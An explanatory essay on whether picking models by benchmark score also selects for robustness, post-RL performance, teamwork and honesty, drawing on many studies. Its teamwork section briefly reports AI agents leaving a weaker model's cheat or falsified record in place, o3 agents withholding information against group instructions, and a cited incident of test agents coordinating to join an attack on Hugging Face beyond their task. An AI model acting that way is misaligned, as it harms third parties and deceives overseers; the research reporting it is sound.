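Researchers often measure robustness by testing a model on shifted data, which differs systematically from the training data. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) found that choosing a model by its accuracy on unshifted data usually works well for shifted data too. The researchers trained more than 3,000 models, from modern neural networks to much older methods, and tested each on both. The shifted data included newly collected versions of standard image sets, satellite images from later years, and wildlife photographs from cameras in new places.

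Most models lost accuracy on the shifted data but ranked in almost the same order. The researchers plotted each model's accuracy on the shifted data against its accuracy on the original data, using scales that stretch the regions near 0% and 100%, and the models fell close to a straight line. For 219 ImageNet models tested on a newly collected version of ImageNet, the line explained 99.6% of the variation. For satellite images, it explained 98.4%. For wildlife photographs, it explained 88% for models pretrained on ImageNet and 54% for those that were not.

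Miller and colleagues also tested some models after every pass through the training data and found that further training moved them along the same line. In those cases, a developer who kept the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on familiar data would also have kept one of the best for shifted data.

Camelyon17 was an exception. The task is to detect tumours in images of breast tissue from several hospitals. The shifted test uses images from a hospital that is absent from the training data and that stains and photographs its samples differently. Among models with 95% accuracy at the training hospitals, accuracy at the new one ranged from about 50%, which is chance level, to 95%.

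Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022) studied the same task in more detail in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*. They took ten networks that differed only in their seed and retrained the last layer of each, using ten new seeds and between one and ten passes through the data, which gave 1,000 versions. Among versions of the same network, accuracy at the familiar hospitals varied very little, but the versions that scored higher there nearly always scored lower at the new hospital.

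To get a wider range, the researchers also trained groups of 24 last layers together, with a penalty that pushed each one to rely on different features of the images. In these larger pools, as accuracy on familiar data increased, accuracy at the new hospital first rose and then fell. When the relationship bends like this, choosing the top scorer can mean choosing a less robust model, even if the overall correlation is positive.

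Teney and colleagues attribute the conflict to shortcuts, which are features that help on familiar data and mislead elsewhere. Suppose most training photographs of waterbirds have water in the background. A model that uses the background as well as the bird will do better on similar photographs, but worse on photographs of waterbirds in a forest. They prove that this can happen even in a linear model. Under their assumptions, adding one more shortcut feature lowers the model's error on familiar data and raises it on data where the shortcut has changed enough.

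In four of five other datasets, they found that accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data were opposed to varying degrees. In two of these, one of waterbirds and one of research papers from different years, the checkpoint in a run that was most accurate on familiar data was generally not the most accurate on shifted data. They do not claim to know how common such conflicts are. The conflicts are not inevitable, since methods that build in more knowledge of the tissue task beat their best results at both the familiar hospitals and the new one.

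### How the pool of models changes the result

These studies disagree partly because they compared different sets of models. Suppose accuracy on shifted data rises by one point for every point of accuracy on familiar data, and other differences between models add scatter with a standard deviation of one point. The correlation between the two accuracies then depends on how much accuracy on familiar data varies among the models compared.

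| Standard deviation of familiar accuracy | Correlation with shifted accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| 10 points | 0.995 |
| 1 point | 0.71 |
| 0.1 points | 0.10 |

Miller and colleagues plotted weak and strong models together, as in the first row, while the 50 ResNet runs were like the last row. A near-perfect line can therefore appear across thousands of varied models even when there is almost no relation among the near-equal checkpoints that a developer has to choose from. This effect, called range restriction, also makes a good hiring test look weak when it is checked only on the people it selected.

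Pooling can also hide a negative relation. When Teney and colleagues kept only the versions of their tissue classifiers trained for ten passes and plotted all ten networks together, the falling pattern disappeared. The models formed a vertical line, with almost the same accuracy on familiar data but very different accuracy at the new hospital. An earlier large study had found the same pattern and reported no conflict between accuracy and robustness.

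Some researchers tune every model for the highest familiar accuracy before measuring robustness. Teney and colleagues object that this discards any model that is more robust but has slightly lower familiar accuracy, so they cannot find a conflict between accuracy and robustness even if one exists. In a study that Teney and colleagues criticise, all the remaining methods had 98% to 99% familiar accuracy. A developer who shortlists checkpoints by familiar accuracy can lose robust models in the same way. How much robustness the developer loses depends on the data. On most of the datasets that Miller and colleagues tested, the shortlist would have contained the robust models.

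An average over the shifted data can also hide groups of examples on which models with higher familiar accuracy do worse. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found such groups in widely used shifted test sets. Some of the groups contained more than half of the examples. MIT EECS's *Why it’s critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, a news article about the study, describes models that diagnose illness from chest X-rays. Some of the best models at one hospital were the worst on up to 75% of the patients at another, but did well enough on the remaining patients to keep a high average.

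The researchers searched for these groups, so the results are closer to a worst case than to what a typical new hospital would see. But they make a straight line on a graph weaker evidence that harmful shortcuts are absent. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* argues that the two accuracies rise together on many test sets because the shifted data does not include the changes that would make a shortcut harmful.

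### Evidence from language models

Most of this research is on image classifiers, but Teney and colleagues re-examined another team's published results on text. On three tests of whether one sentence follows from another, models that were more accurate on data like their training data tended to be less accurate on shifted data. The training data for this task contains well-known shortcuts. On question answering, where the shifts were milder, accuracy on the two kinds of data rose together.

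*Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) studied two newer models that handle both text and images, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision and Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The researchers fine-tuned each model on sets with an increasing share of examples containing misleading cues, then tested it on kinds of misleading cue not used in the fine-tuning. As the share rose, accuracy on misleading examples improved and accuracy on ordinary ones fell. A developer who compared the resulting versions only on ordinary examples would tend to reject those that best resisted misleading cues. The researchers created these differences deliberately, so the study does not show how the two accuracies are related among checkpoints from an ordinary training run.

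Small networks built for a single task can differ extremely in how they perform on shifted data. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) compared several designs on a reasoning task, and the one with the lowest error on familiar data (1.8) had the highest error on shifted data (11,916). Another design had learned to rely on the size of a number instead of the true-or-false flag it should have used, and this method stopped working when the numbers changed.

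A developer could test for robustness directly, but a model can still score well on a small test by luck. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways to correct classifiers that rely on shortcuts. The researchers chose settings by average accuracy across groups of validation examples, and in most datasets the rarest groups had only two examples each. The chosen settings did much worse on the final test than in validation, and on the harder datasets, choosing by validation score sometimes led to the wrong settings. If there are two possible answers, a model that guesses will get both examples right a quarter of the time, so among 27 variants that all guess on a rare group, about seven would get a perfect score on it.

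### Fine-tuning scores and results after reinforcement learning

Developers often train reasoning models in two stages after initial training on large amounts of text. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate worked solutions, which often come from a stronger model. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts problems itself, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The second stage is expensive, so developers commonly start it from the checkpoint that scores best after the first.

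Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, tested whether the model that scores best after fine-tuning also scores best after reinforcement learning. They used more than a million GPU hours to train hundreds of models based on Llama 3 8B, Mistral NeMo 12B and Qwen3 4B, and scored them on seven mathematics benchmarks. Some comparisons varied how many worked solutions a model saw and how often it saw each one, while others varied which solutions it saw, such as the shortest, the longest or a random selection. They ran reinforcement learning at least four times for each starting point.

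Fine-tuning scores were useful but imperfect predictors of final scores. In one set of Llama models, they explained 43% of the variation, a correlation of about 0.66. By *r* × *i*, the model with the highest fine-tuning score out of 16 should finish about 1.2 standard deviations above average. With a correlation of 0.95, it should finish about 1.7 standard deviations above.

Some ways of raising the fine-tuning score reduced what the model later gained from reinforcement learning. Training on the same solutions eight times gave better fine-tuning scores than training on them twice, but worse final results. Short solutions raised scores quickly, probably because they resemble what the model already writes, but models trained on them finished lower than those trained on a random selection. In one comparison on a single benchmark, models trained on varied solutions without repetition started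 about 5 points behind models trained on repeated ones and finished about 6 points ahead. However, in most experiments, training on half the solutions twice was better than training on all of them once, both before and after reinforcement learning.

Qwen3 behaved differently from the other two models. Fine-tuning raised its scores substantially, but its final results mostly stayed the same or got worse, and some versions finished below a model that had not been fine-tuned. For Qwen3, the fine-tuning score was nearly useless for choosing a starting point.

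Kang and colleagues propose two other predictors. One is held-out loss, which is validation loss measured on worked solutions left out of the fine-tuning. When a model repeated the same data too often, its benchmark score kept rising but so did this loss, and it then gained less from reinforcement learning. The other predictor, called Pass@*k*, is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a problem succeeds. If *c* of a model's *n* recorded attempts are correct, then

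Pass@*k* = 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts from *n*. The fraction is the chance that all the chosen attempts are wrong. If a model solves a problem in 5 of 256 attempts, a single attempt has a 2% chance of success, but 64 attempts have a 77% chance.

Two hypothetical models show why Pass@64, the share of problems solved at least once in 64 attempts, might predict later gains. One always solves half the problems and never solves the rest, while the other solves every problem half the time. Both score 50% on single attempts, but their Pass@64 scores are 50% and almost 100%. Reinforcement learning of the kind Kang and colleagues used can learn from a problem only if at least one attempt succeeds, so the first model has little left to learn, while the second has successful attempts to learn from on every problem.

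The table gives the rank correlation between the final result and the result that each measure predicted.

| What varied | Model | Fine-tuning score | Held-out loss | Pass@64 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount and repetition of data | Llama 3 8B | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Amount and repetition of data | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of solutions | Llama 3 8B | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
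| Choice of solutions | Mistral NeMo 12B | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss is missing from the last two rows because no single held-out set would be fair to models trained on different kinds of solutions. Each row is based on only 10 to 17 starting points, all the tests were in mathematics, and Qwen3 is not included. Pass@64 is also slow to measure because the model has to attempt every problem at least 64 times.

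Chang and colleagues found that choosing a checkpoint by validation loss gave a less accurate model than keeping the last one. This need not contradict the result for held-out loss, because they measured accuracy straight after fine-tuning, and the best checkpoint to release now can be a poor one to train further.

### When the better start finishes lower

Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning*, fine-tuned models with different methods and then gave every model the same reinforcement learning. Some methods concentrated on the parts of a worked solution to which the model already gave high probability, some concentrated on the low-probability parts, and others penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour. They report that on logic puzzles, fine-tuning Qwen3 1.7B with TopLogP, which ignores the low-probability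 parts, gave the best scores before reinforcement learning and the worst after it.

The paper's detailed results are less clear-cut, as these four starting points show.

| Fine-tuning method | Solved before reinforcement learning | Solved after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 22.5% | 30.0% |
| TopLogP | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Weak penalty for drifting | 10.0% | 42.75% |
| Strong penalty for drifting | 5.0% | 8.75% |

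Ordinary fine-tuning started slightly higher than TopLogP, and the strong penalty finished slightly lower. Nearly all the percentages are multiples of 1.25, which suggests a test of 80 puzzles, so these differences are probably only one or two puzzles. The reversal between TopLogP and the weak penalty is much too large to come from the choice of puzzles. A developer who chose TopLogP over the weak penalty because it solved twice as many puzzles at the start would have ended up with a model that solved less than a quarter as many.

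Scores before and after reinforcement learning have a correlation of about +0.28 across all 12 starting points for this model, and about +0.50 across the eight starting points for the larger Qwen3 4B. Both samples are so small that the true correlation could be zero. The results suggest that picking the top scorer is a weak way to choose a starting point, but they do not show that it is worse than picking at random.

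Checkpoints with equal scores can also gain very different amounts from further training. Three versions of Qwen3 4B each solved 32.5% of the puzzles before reinforcement learning and 33.75%, 38.75% and 63.75% after it. Unlike the ResNet runs, which differed only by chance, these versions had also been trained with different methods. The version that improved most used Zhang and colleagues' own method, PEAR, which gives more weight to a step in a worked solution if the model would be likely to continue from it as the solution does. They argue that ordinary fine-tuning spends effort on imitating solutions the model would rarely produce by itself, and that this is mostly wasted once the model starts learning from its own attempts.

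They also found that success over many attempts did not reliably rank the starting points, which conflicts with the results for Pass@64. This part of their evidence is weak because, for two of the starting points, the table lists a lower success rate with 128 attempts than with 8, which should not happen if both figures come from the same model and puzzles.

The second stage can also change robustness. According to Zhang and colleagues, other studies from 2025 found that fine-tuning tends to reduce accuracy on shifted data, while reinforcement learning more often improves it and can reverse part of the loss from fine-tuning. A developer who compares the robustness of checkpoints after fine-tuning may therefore be measuring differences that will shrink before release.

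## Teamwork in high-scoring models

Most benchmarks test a model working alone, but companies increasingly use models in teams with other models or with people. To test whether choosing models by solo score affects teamwork, researchers have to separate teamwork from ability, since a model that can't do a task alone will usually fail at it in a team too. They give a model the same task alone and in a team, and measure how much worse it does in the team.

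### A test with a difficult colleague

*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Collaborative Intelligence Benchmark. It has 240 tasks, 30 for each of eight aspects of teamwork, which the researchers built from accident reports, clinical cases, recorded negotiations and older benchmarks. The model does each task first alone with all the information, then in a small team where everyone behaves well. In the test itself, one teammate causes trouble, for example by pressing for an unsafe shortcut or by withdrawing from the discussion without sharing a fact the team needs.

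The difficult teammate follows a script. Other language models label each message from the tested model, for example as agreeing or objecting, and the label determines the teammate's next prewritten line. Every tested model therefore faces much the same trouble, which would not be the case with a live partner. Code then checks the outcome, such as whether the team's answer matches the answer key. Two people labelled 40 of the messages between them, and their labels matched the language models' on 33.

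Each model is scored only on the tasks it solved alone, 238 for GPT-6 Astra and 129 for gpt-oss-120b, so weaker models might have been scored on easier tasks. Wu and colleagues checked this by estimating how each model would have done on the tasks left out, and no model moved more than one place in the ranking. Scoring models this way probably doesn't remove the effect of ability completely, because a model that only just manages a task alone may fail once it also has to work with a colleague.

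At default settings, the 18 models scored between 19.1 (gpt-oss-120b) and 76.6 (Gemini 4 Argon) out of 100. They scored 20 to 47 points higher in teams where nothing went wrong. The table gives average scores for five leading models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and for seven open-weight models.

| Aspect of teamwork | Leading models | Open-weight models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting misconduct | 100 | 78 |
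| Resisting unsafe pressure | 96 | 75 |
| Sharing and seeking information | 88 | 30 |
| Keeping the team on track | 83 | 53 |
| Taking over flawed work | 81 | 45 |
| Taking initiative | 73 | 16 |
| Emotional intelligence | 45 | 9 |
| Handling conflict | 16 | 25 |

The leading models almost always refused to take unsafe shortcuts, but they did not always undo the ones another model had taken. When they took over a session in which a weaker model had already cheated or falsified a record, they passed 81% of the tests, compared with 97% when they did the same tasks from the start. In most of the coding takeovers they failed, the final program still contained the cheat.

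When models failed to take initiative, it was mostly because they didn't notice that anything needed doing. In one task, a supplier announced a price rise while a colleague who had planned a large order was on leave. GPT-6 Astra found the order and placed it early, saving the team £1,677. Claude Opus 5.5 read the notice four times but protected only its own orders. In another task, a colleague's surgery list put a patient with a latex allergy fourth, although the rules required him to go first. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the list and got him moved, while GPT-6 Astra never opened it. Both models could do both tasks when working alone.

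### Why more capable models give in

Wu and colleagues compared their teamwork scores with the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which measures capability by combining tests of coding, scientific reasoning, general knowledge and work as an agent. Across the 17 models with an index score, overall teamwork had a correlation of 0.92 with capability. Seven of the eight aspects of teamwork had correlations between 0.75 and 0.95, but handling conflict had a correlation of −0.34.

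In the conflict tasks, the model divides resources with a teammate who demands a particular split and threatens to leave. The goal is to agree on the split with the highest combined value for both sides. In one task, based on a recorded negotiation, two groups of campers share food, water and firewood. Claude Opus 5.5 asked what each side needed and proposed the best split, worth 39 points. When the other group's leader threatened to walk away, the model accepted a split worth 37.

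When the leading models worked alone and could see both sides' needs, they found the best split every time. They found it in 84% of runs with a calm teammate and 14% with a pushy one. They asked about the pushy teammate's needs in 99% of runs, then accepted that teammate's offer in 81%. People also find these negotiations hard. Some of the tasks were based on 13 real pairs of people, and only one pair reached the best deal, though each person was bargaining for themselves rather than for the joint total.

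Wu and colleagues think that the qualities that help a model in the other tasks also make it too accommodating. Models that did better on the other seven aspects asked about the teammate's needs more often (a correlation of 0.81) and gave in more often (0.53). They also ran six models at two levels of reasoning effort. With more reasoning, the models improved on average at taking initiative and at responding to an upset colleague, but all six got worse at handling conflict. This comparison is better evidence than the correlations because it changes only how much each model reasons.

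The negative correlation is weaker evidence, partly because of how the benchmark scores these tasks. A model gets 1 point for the best deal, half a point for holding firm without reaching it, and nothing for giving in. How often a model reached the best deal was unrelated to its performance on the other seven aspects. Weaker models did better on conflict because they earned more half points. Open-weight models held firm without reaching the best deal in 28% of runs, compared with 5% for the leading models.

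Holding firm did not help the team much either. Deals made after giving in averaged 93% of the best possible total. When a model held firm, about a quarter of the runs ended with no deal, and the deals in the rest averaged 90%. The correlation also depends heavily on Nemotron 3 Ultra, which had the second-lowest capability and the highest conflict score. Without that model, the correlation shrinks from −0.34 to about −0.11. More capable models seem to give in more under pressure, but their teams lost very little as a result in these tasks.

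Going along with other agents can do more damage in other settings. Wu and colleagues cite a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test found a way to communicate and joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents had recognised that the attack was outside their task. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, concluded that they joined in partly because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

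### What models lose when they work in pairs

*The Collaboration Gap* (Davidson, Fourney and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models on small mazes under three conditions. First, each model got the whole map. Then it got two incomplete maps, with different squares hidden, that together showed everything. Finally, two copies of the model got one incomplete map each and had to talk to each other and agree on every move. The last two conditions provide the same information and differ only in the number of agents, so comparing them shows what a model loses by having to collaborate.

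Almost all the models did worse in pairs than alone. Small models trained to imitate larger ones tended to lose the most, while GPT-5 lost almost nothing. About half the models solved nearly every maze alone, so a buyer could not have told them apart by their solo scores. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1 mini could both solve the mazes alone, but o3 did much better in pairs. It opened by proposing a coordinate system, describing its map and asking for the missing squares. GPT-4.1 mini explained its symbols but did not say how to name a square. In one conversation between two copies of Grok 3, one gave the row first and the other the column, so they were describing different squares, and neither copy detected the mismatch.

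A model's results also depended on its partner and on which model spoke first. When o3 worked with GPT-4.1 mini, the pair scored 0.77 if o3 began and 0.62 if GPT-4.1 mini did, where 1 means they reached the goal. A single opening message from o3 improved the results of two weaker models, even when another weak model then replaced o3.

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Collaboration Tax*, extended this method to 32 puzzles and 11 models. They define the tax as a model's score when it has all the information minus the score of two copies that each have half. The model working alone can also revise its answer, since a pair can correct mistakes as it talks. The puzzles are easy for one agent, so the researchers attribute the difference to coordination rather than reasoning.

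They trace the loss to four kinds of mistake: stating facts that neither agent had, not asking the partner for missing facts, not combining the two halves before answering, and accepting the partner's answer without checking it. Adding an instruction against each mistake recovered about 38% of the loss (uncertainty range 24% to 52%). This suggests that the models can do the reasoning, since a few sentences would be unlikely to help this much if they could not.

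The weakest models lost roughly half of their solo success, and the strongest lost the least. A buyer who chose by solo score would therefore tend to get a better solver that also lost less. Mixed pairs scored closer to the stronger model's level. Two copies of GPT-5 scored 0.93 on average and two copies of GPT-4.1 nano scored 0.35, while one of each scored between 0.71 and 0.76, depending on which model spoke first.

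These puzzles are much simpler than most paid work. Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* describes a test with more than 650 software tasks. The best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs. A model that shows a small loss on puzzles may therefore show a larger one on a big software project.

### Models that withhold free help

A model that can coordinate well may still not help its teammates. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (Yadav, Black and Sourbut, 2026) describes a game in which ten copies of a model each hold different pieces of information and earn revenue by completing tasks that need pieces held by others. An agent that sends a piece keeps a copy, and its own revenue doesn't change. Every agent's instructions are to maximise the group's total revenue, so the best policy is to answer every request.

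Across eight models, the correlation between capability and the group's output was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to +0.8, so a strong link in either direction is possible. Yadav and colleagues measured capability by Chatbot Arena scores, which may be a poor guide to teamwork. Wu and colleagues found that Chatbot Arena scores had a correlation of 0.76 with teamwork, compared with 0.92 for the Artificial Analysis index.

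The researchers automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate unwillingness to cooperate from inability. In one version, software made every request and the agents decided only whether to answer. In the other, software answered every request, so the agents only had to ask for what they needed and submit finished tasks. The table gives the group's output as a share of what perfect cooperation would achieve.

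| Model | Ordinary game | Requests automated | Answers automated |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |

The o3 agents could clearly play the game, since they did almost perfectly once the software shared information for them. In their private reasoning, they often described information as something to bargain with. A bonus of a tenth of a task's revenue for each piece they sent nearly tripled their output. The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In the ordinary game it answered about 95% of requests, yet its output fell by two-thirds when the software made the requests. Automating the requests may therefore have changed how the agents behaved, as well as showing how willing they were to share.

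The results for o3 in the two studies also show how much teamwork depends on the situation. o3 cooperated well in the mazes, where both agents had to reach the same goal, but poorly in this game, where each agent had its own revenue even though the instructions put the group first. A buyer who tested o3 in only one of these settings could easily have misjudged its behavior in the other.

### Teams of models and people

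When a person makes the final decision, the most accurate model may not be the most useful one. In *Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (2020), Bansal, Nushi and colleagues compare this to tennis, where the top-ranked singles player is not necessarily the best doubles partner. They consider a person who sees a classifier's recommendation and its confidence, then either accepts the recommendation or solves the problem themselves.

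Suppose a right decision is worth 1, a wrong one costs *β*, and working out the answer costs *λ* in effort. Accepting a recommendation that has a probability *p* of being right is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*β* on average. If the person is right with probability *a*, working it out is worth *a* − (1 − *a*)*β* − *λ*. Accepting is therefore the better choice when

*p* ≥ *a* − *λ*/(1 + *β*)

Suppose a correct decision earns 1 point, a mistake loses 1 point, and doing the work without the classifier loses 0.5 points. A person who is always right should then accept only recommendations that are at least 75% likely to be right. Below that level the person does the work anyway, so the classifier's accuracy there doesn't affect the team's score.

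In the researchers' example, one classifier gets two groups of cases right but is unsure about one group, so the person has to check those cases. A second classifier is confident and right about those cases but gets the other group wrong. The second classifier is less accurate but gives the person more recommendations that are safe to accept. Two invented classifiers illustrate the effect in numbers, using the costs above.

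| Classifier | Cases where it is confident (and always right) | Accuracy on the other cases | Overall accuracy | Value to the team per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 40% | 70% | 82% | 0.70 |
| Second | 60% | 50% | 80% | 0.80 |

The argument is sound, but the paper's experiments give it little practical support. Bansal and colleagues trained classifiers to maximise the team's expected payoff instead of the classifiers' accuracy. On the four real datasets, which covered lending, reoffending and deaths in hospital, the payoff calculated from the classifiers' confidence scores mostly rose, but the payoff from their right and wrong answers fell on all four. The researchers also searched exhaustively through simple classifiers on reduced versions of the same data, and the best gain in actual payoff was 0.007 per case. The person in all these experiments was simulated and always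 made the rational choice.

Riedl and Weidmann, in *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, analysed data from 667 people working with AI and found that skill at working with AI is distinct from skill at solving problems alone. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with AI, but not on their own. This finding is about differences between people, so it does not show whether a model with a higher solo score helps people more. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI evaluation with humans*, argue that developers should evaluate teams of people and AI, because the usual tests measure how well AI does without people. It is still unclear how much choosing a model by its solo score helps teams that include people.

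### What a buyer gets by choosing on solo score

The results from Wu and colleagues can be used to check the formula *r* × *i*. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest capability index of the 17 models, about 1.3 standard deviations above the average. With a correlation of 0.92, the formula predicts a teamwork score of about 72 for this model, and its actual score was 71. The average was 53, so a buyer who chose the most capable model would have got a much better teammate than by picking at random.

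That buyer would not have got the best teammate, however, because three models with lower capability scored higher on teamwork. Gemini 4 Argon scored 76.6, while Claude Fable 5.1, with nearly the same capability index, scored 65.3. A model's teamwork score is typically about 6 points above or below the trend for its capability index. The correlation between capability and teamwork is far higher than the 0.23 between ability and helpful conduct among employees, perhaps because these models vary more in ability than job applicants do.

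Among the six most capable models, teamwork and capability have a correlation of about −0.5. This is weak evidence that the two conflict in highly capable models. The three highest on the index are all Claude models and the other three come from Google and OpenAI, so the correlation mostly reflects a difference between companies. A correlation this large could also easily arise by chance among six independent models, even if the true correlation were zero.

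The comparison of reasoning levels is the closest evidence for a developer choosing among versions of one model. More reasoning usually raises solo scores, and it also raised the teamwork scores of five of the six models by 2.7 to 5.7 points. The sixth model's teamwork score, that of Kimi K3.1 Pro, fell 3.7 points, mainly because the model took less initiative. It wrote more but used its tools less, so it read less of the team's shared files and missed problems there.

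Choosing by solo score therefore tends to improve overall teamwork in a varied pool, though it may also favour models that give in too easily. It is a much weaker guide among similar models. Suppose the capability scores of 27 variants of one model have a standard deviation of one index point, and their teamwork scores vary around the trend as widely as those of the 17 models. The correlation between capability and teamwork would then be only about 0.2. On average, the most capable variant would score about 2.5 points above the group's mean for teamwork, compared with about 12 for the best teammate.

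## Ways to choose models that protect unmeasured traits

A developer or buyer who cares about honesty, robustness or teamwork can consider that trait in several ways when choosing a model, but each way has drawbacks.

### Breaking ties on another trait

The easiest method is to treat models as equal if their benchmark scores are too close to separate, then choose among them on a different trait. For example, the leading tier on SWE-bench Verified contained 13 models. If a trait is normally distributed and unrelated to their scores, the best of the 13 will on average be 1.67 standard deviations above their mean. A buyer who could measure the trait perfectly would gain the full 1.67. With a test that correlates at 0.6 with the trait, the average gain would be about 1.0 standard deviation (0.6 × 1.67).

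The tier held anywhere from 4 to 29 models, depending on the statistical assumptions, but the gain varies much less than that.

| Models treated as tied | Gain with a perfect measure | Gain with a correlation of 0.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.62 |
| 13 | 1.67 | 1.00 |
| 29 | 2.03 | 1.22 |

A fairly small test can be enough. Suppose the models admit ignorance on about half of unanswerable questions on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points between models. Scores on a test of about 56 questions would correlate at 0.6 with the models' true rates, and scores on a test of about 430 questions would correlate at 0.9. If the standard deviation is only 1 point, as it might be among checkpoints of one run, reaching 0.6 takes about 1,400 questions.

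The buyer gives up a little performance, because tied models may still differ in true accuracy. If the true accuracies of the 13 models have a standard deviation of 1 point and each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, choosing the top scorer would gain at most about 0.8 points over choosing by an unrelated trait.

The gain in the other trait is smaller if some of the tied entries run the same model, as on SWE-bench Verified. If the 13 entries contained only eight distinct models, and honesty depended only on the model, the gain from a perfect measure of honesty would be 1.42 standard deviations instead of 1.67. The gain in each trait is also smaller when the buyer cares about several. A buyer who picks the model with the best average across four unrelated traits gains about 0.83 standard deviations on each.

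### Minimum standards and weighted sums

Tie-breaking protects a trait only among the top scorers. A developer can make the trait count across the whole pool by setting a minimum standard for it, which hiring researchers call a hurdle, or by adding it to the score with some weight. The table compares these rules for 27 variants whose honesty is unrelated to their scores, assuming the developer can measure both exactly. The averages are in standard deviations.

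| How the developer chooses | Score | Honesty | Chance of below-average honesty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Highest score | +2.0 | 0 | 50% |
| Highest score among variants with above-average honesty | +1.7 | +0.8 | 0% |
| Highest sum, with honesty counting half as much | +1.8 | +0.9 | 17% |
| Highest sum, with equal weights | +1.4 | +1.4 | 4% |

The weighted sum that counts honesty half as much as the score does slightly better on both traits than the minimum honesty standard, because it also rewards honesty above that standard. But about one time in six, it picks a variant with below-average honesty and an exceptional score. A minimum is therefore the better choice when lacking a trait would do serious damage, while a weighted sum works well for traits where more is better.

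A minimum score gives less protection when the test is noisy. If the honesty test correlates at 0.6 with true honesty, about 30% of the variants that pass are less honest than average, and the passing variants average +0.5 in true honesty instead of +0.8.

Additional minimums also tend to lower the best score available, because fewer variants pass them all. If 80% of variants pass each test and the tests are unrelated, about a third pass five of them, which leaves around nine of the 27. The best of nine scores about 1.5 standard deviations above average, compared with 2.0 for the best of 27. With ten tests, about three variants remain on average, and none remain about one time in 20. The developers of the Tamil model Agaram ran into this problem and waived a condition.

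Employers have long faced a similar choice. Ability tests tend to favour white applicants over Black applicants, and some employers responded by setting a very low minimum score on the test instead of adding the test score to other scores. Sackett and colleagues write that this reduces the difference between the groups but loses much of the improvement in job performance that the test could bring. A minimum that nearly everyone can pass hardly affects who gets the job.

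Their figures also show that removing a measure can reduce predictive accuracy only slightly when other measures capture much of the same information. The best weighted sum of six hiring measures has a correlation of 0.61 with job performance, and leaving out the ability test lowers it to 0.56. An employer hiring the top tenth of applicants would lose only about 0.09 standard deviations of performance. The ability test looked far more important under the older validity figures, where leaving it out lowered the correlation from 0.66 to 0.46. A developer who worries that giving weight to honesty will reduce capability too much could run the same check on its own benchmarks.

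The weights that best predict one outcome can fail to protect a trait. In the same analysis, situational judgement tests, which ask what a person would do in a work dilemma, have a weight of −0.13, although people who do well on them tend to perform better. The weight is negative because the tests overlap with the other measures. Honesty could get a negative weight in the same way if a developer calculated weights to predict customer satisfaction. Such a calculation can't determine how much honesty matters, so the developer has to decide.

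De Corte, Lievens and Sackett (2007), in *Combining predictors to achieve optimal trade-offs between selection quality and adverse impact*, proposed a way to make that decision easier for employers who want both good performance and a diverse workforce. Their method finds the sets of weights for which neither goal can improve without some loss on the other, so the employer can see what they would give up with each choice. In the example of 27 variants, giving honesty half weight lowers the score by 0.2 standard deviations and raises honesty by 0.9. Moving from half to equal weight lowers the score by another 0.4 and raises honesty by only another 0.5.

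Anyone who publishes a combined score also has to consider how laboratories will respond to it. In the model by Haupt and colleagues, the best weight for a single test item is

weight = *w* × *x* / (*x* + *a* × *s*)

where *w* is the item's value to society, *x* is how easily a laboratory can improve it, *s* is the variance of its noise, and *a* is the laboratory's aversion to risk. An item with no noise gets its full value as its weight. If *a* × *s* equals *x*, it gets half. A noisy honesty test would therefore get less weight in a public ranking than honesty deserves, because laboratories would see work on it as a gamble. Making the test more reliable would justify a higher weight.

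### Testing the candidates that lost

To learn how the benchmark score and the trait correlate across the candidate pool, developers have to measure the trait in the losing candidates too. Similarly, Sackett and colleagues recommend that employers who are checking a test on current staff also give it to applicants, without using the scores to hire, to see how much scores vary before selection.

A laboratory could run a useful minimum study during an ordinary release:

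1. Before testing the trait, write down the full list of candidates, the score that will decide between them, and the trait of interest. Include any variants that staff have already rejected for bad behaviour.
2. Record which candidate the score alone would choose.
3. Give every candidate the same trait test, using different questions from those behind the score. Split the questions in half to estimate the test's reliability.
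4. Publish the pool correlation with its uncertainty range, the trait's standard deviation in ordinary units, and the average among high scorers compared with the whole pool. The last comparison would reveal a curved relation.
5. Report how the candidate from step 2 ranked on the trait, and whether the laboratory released it.

The laboratory doesn't have to release a model it now knows to be dishonest. The study still works if the laboratory chooses another candidate, as long as it has recorded which one it would have chosen by score.

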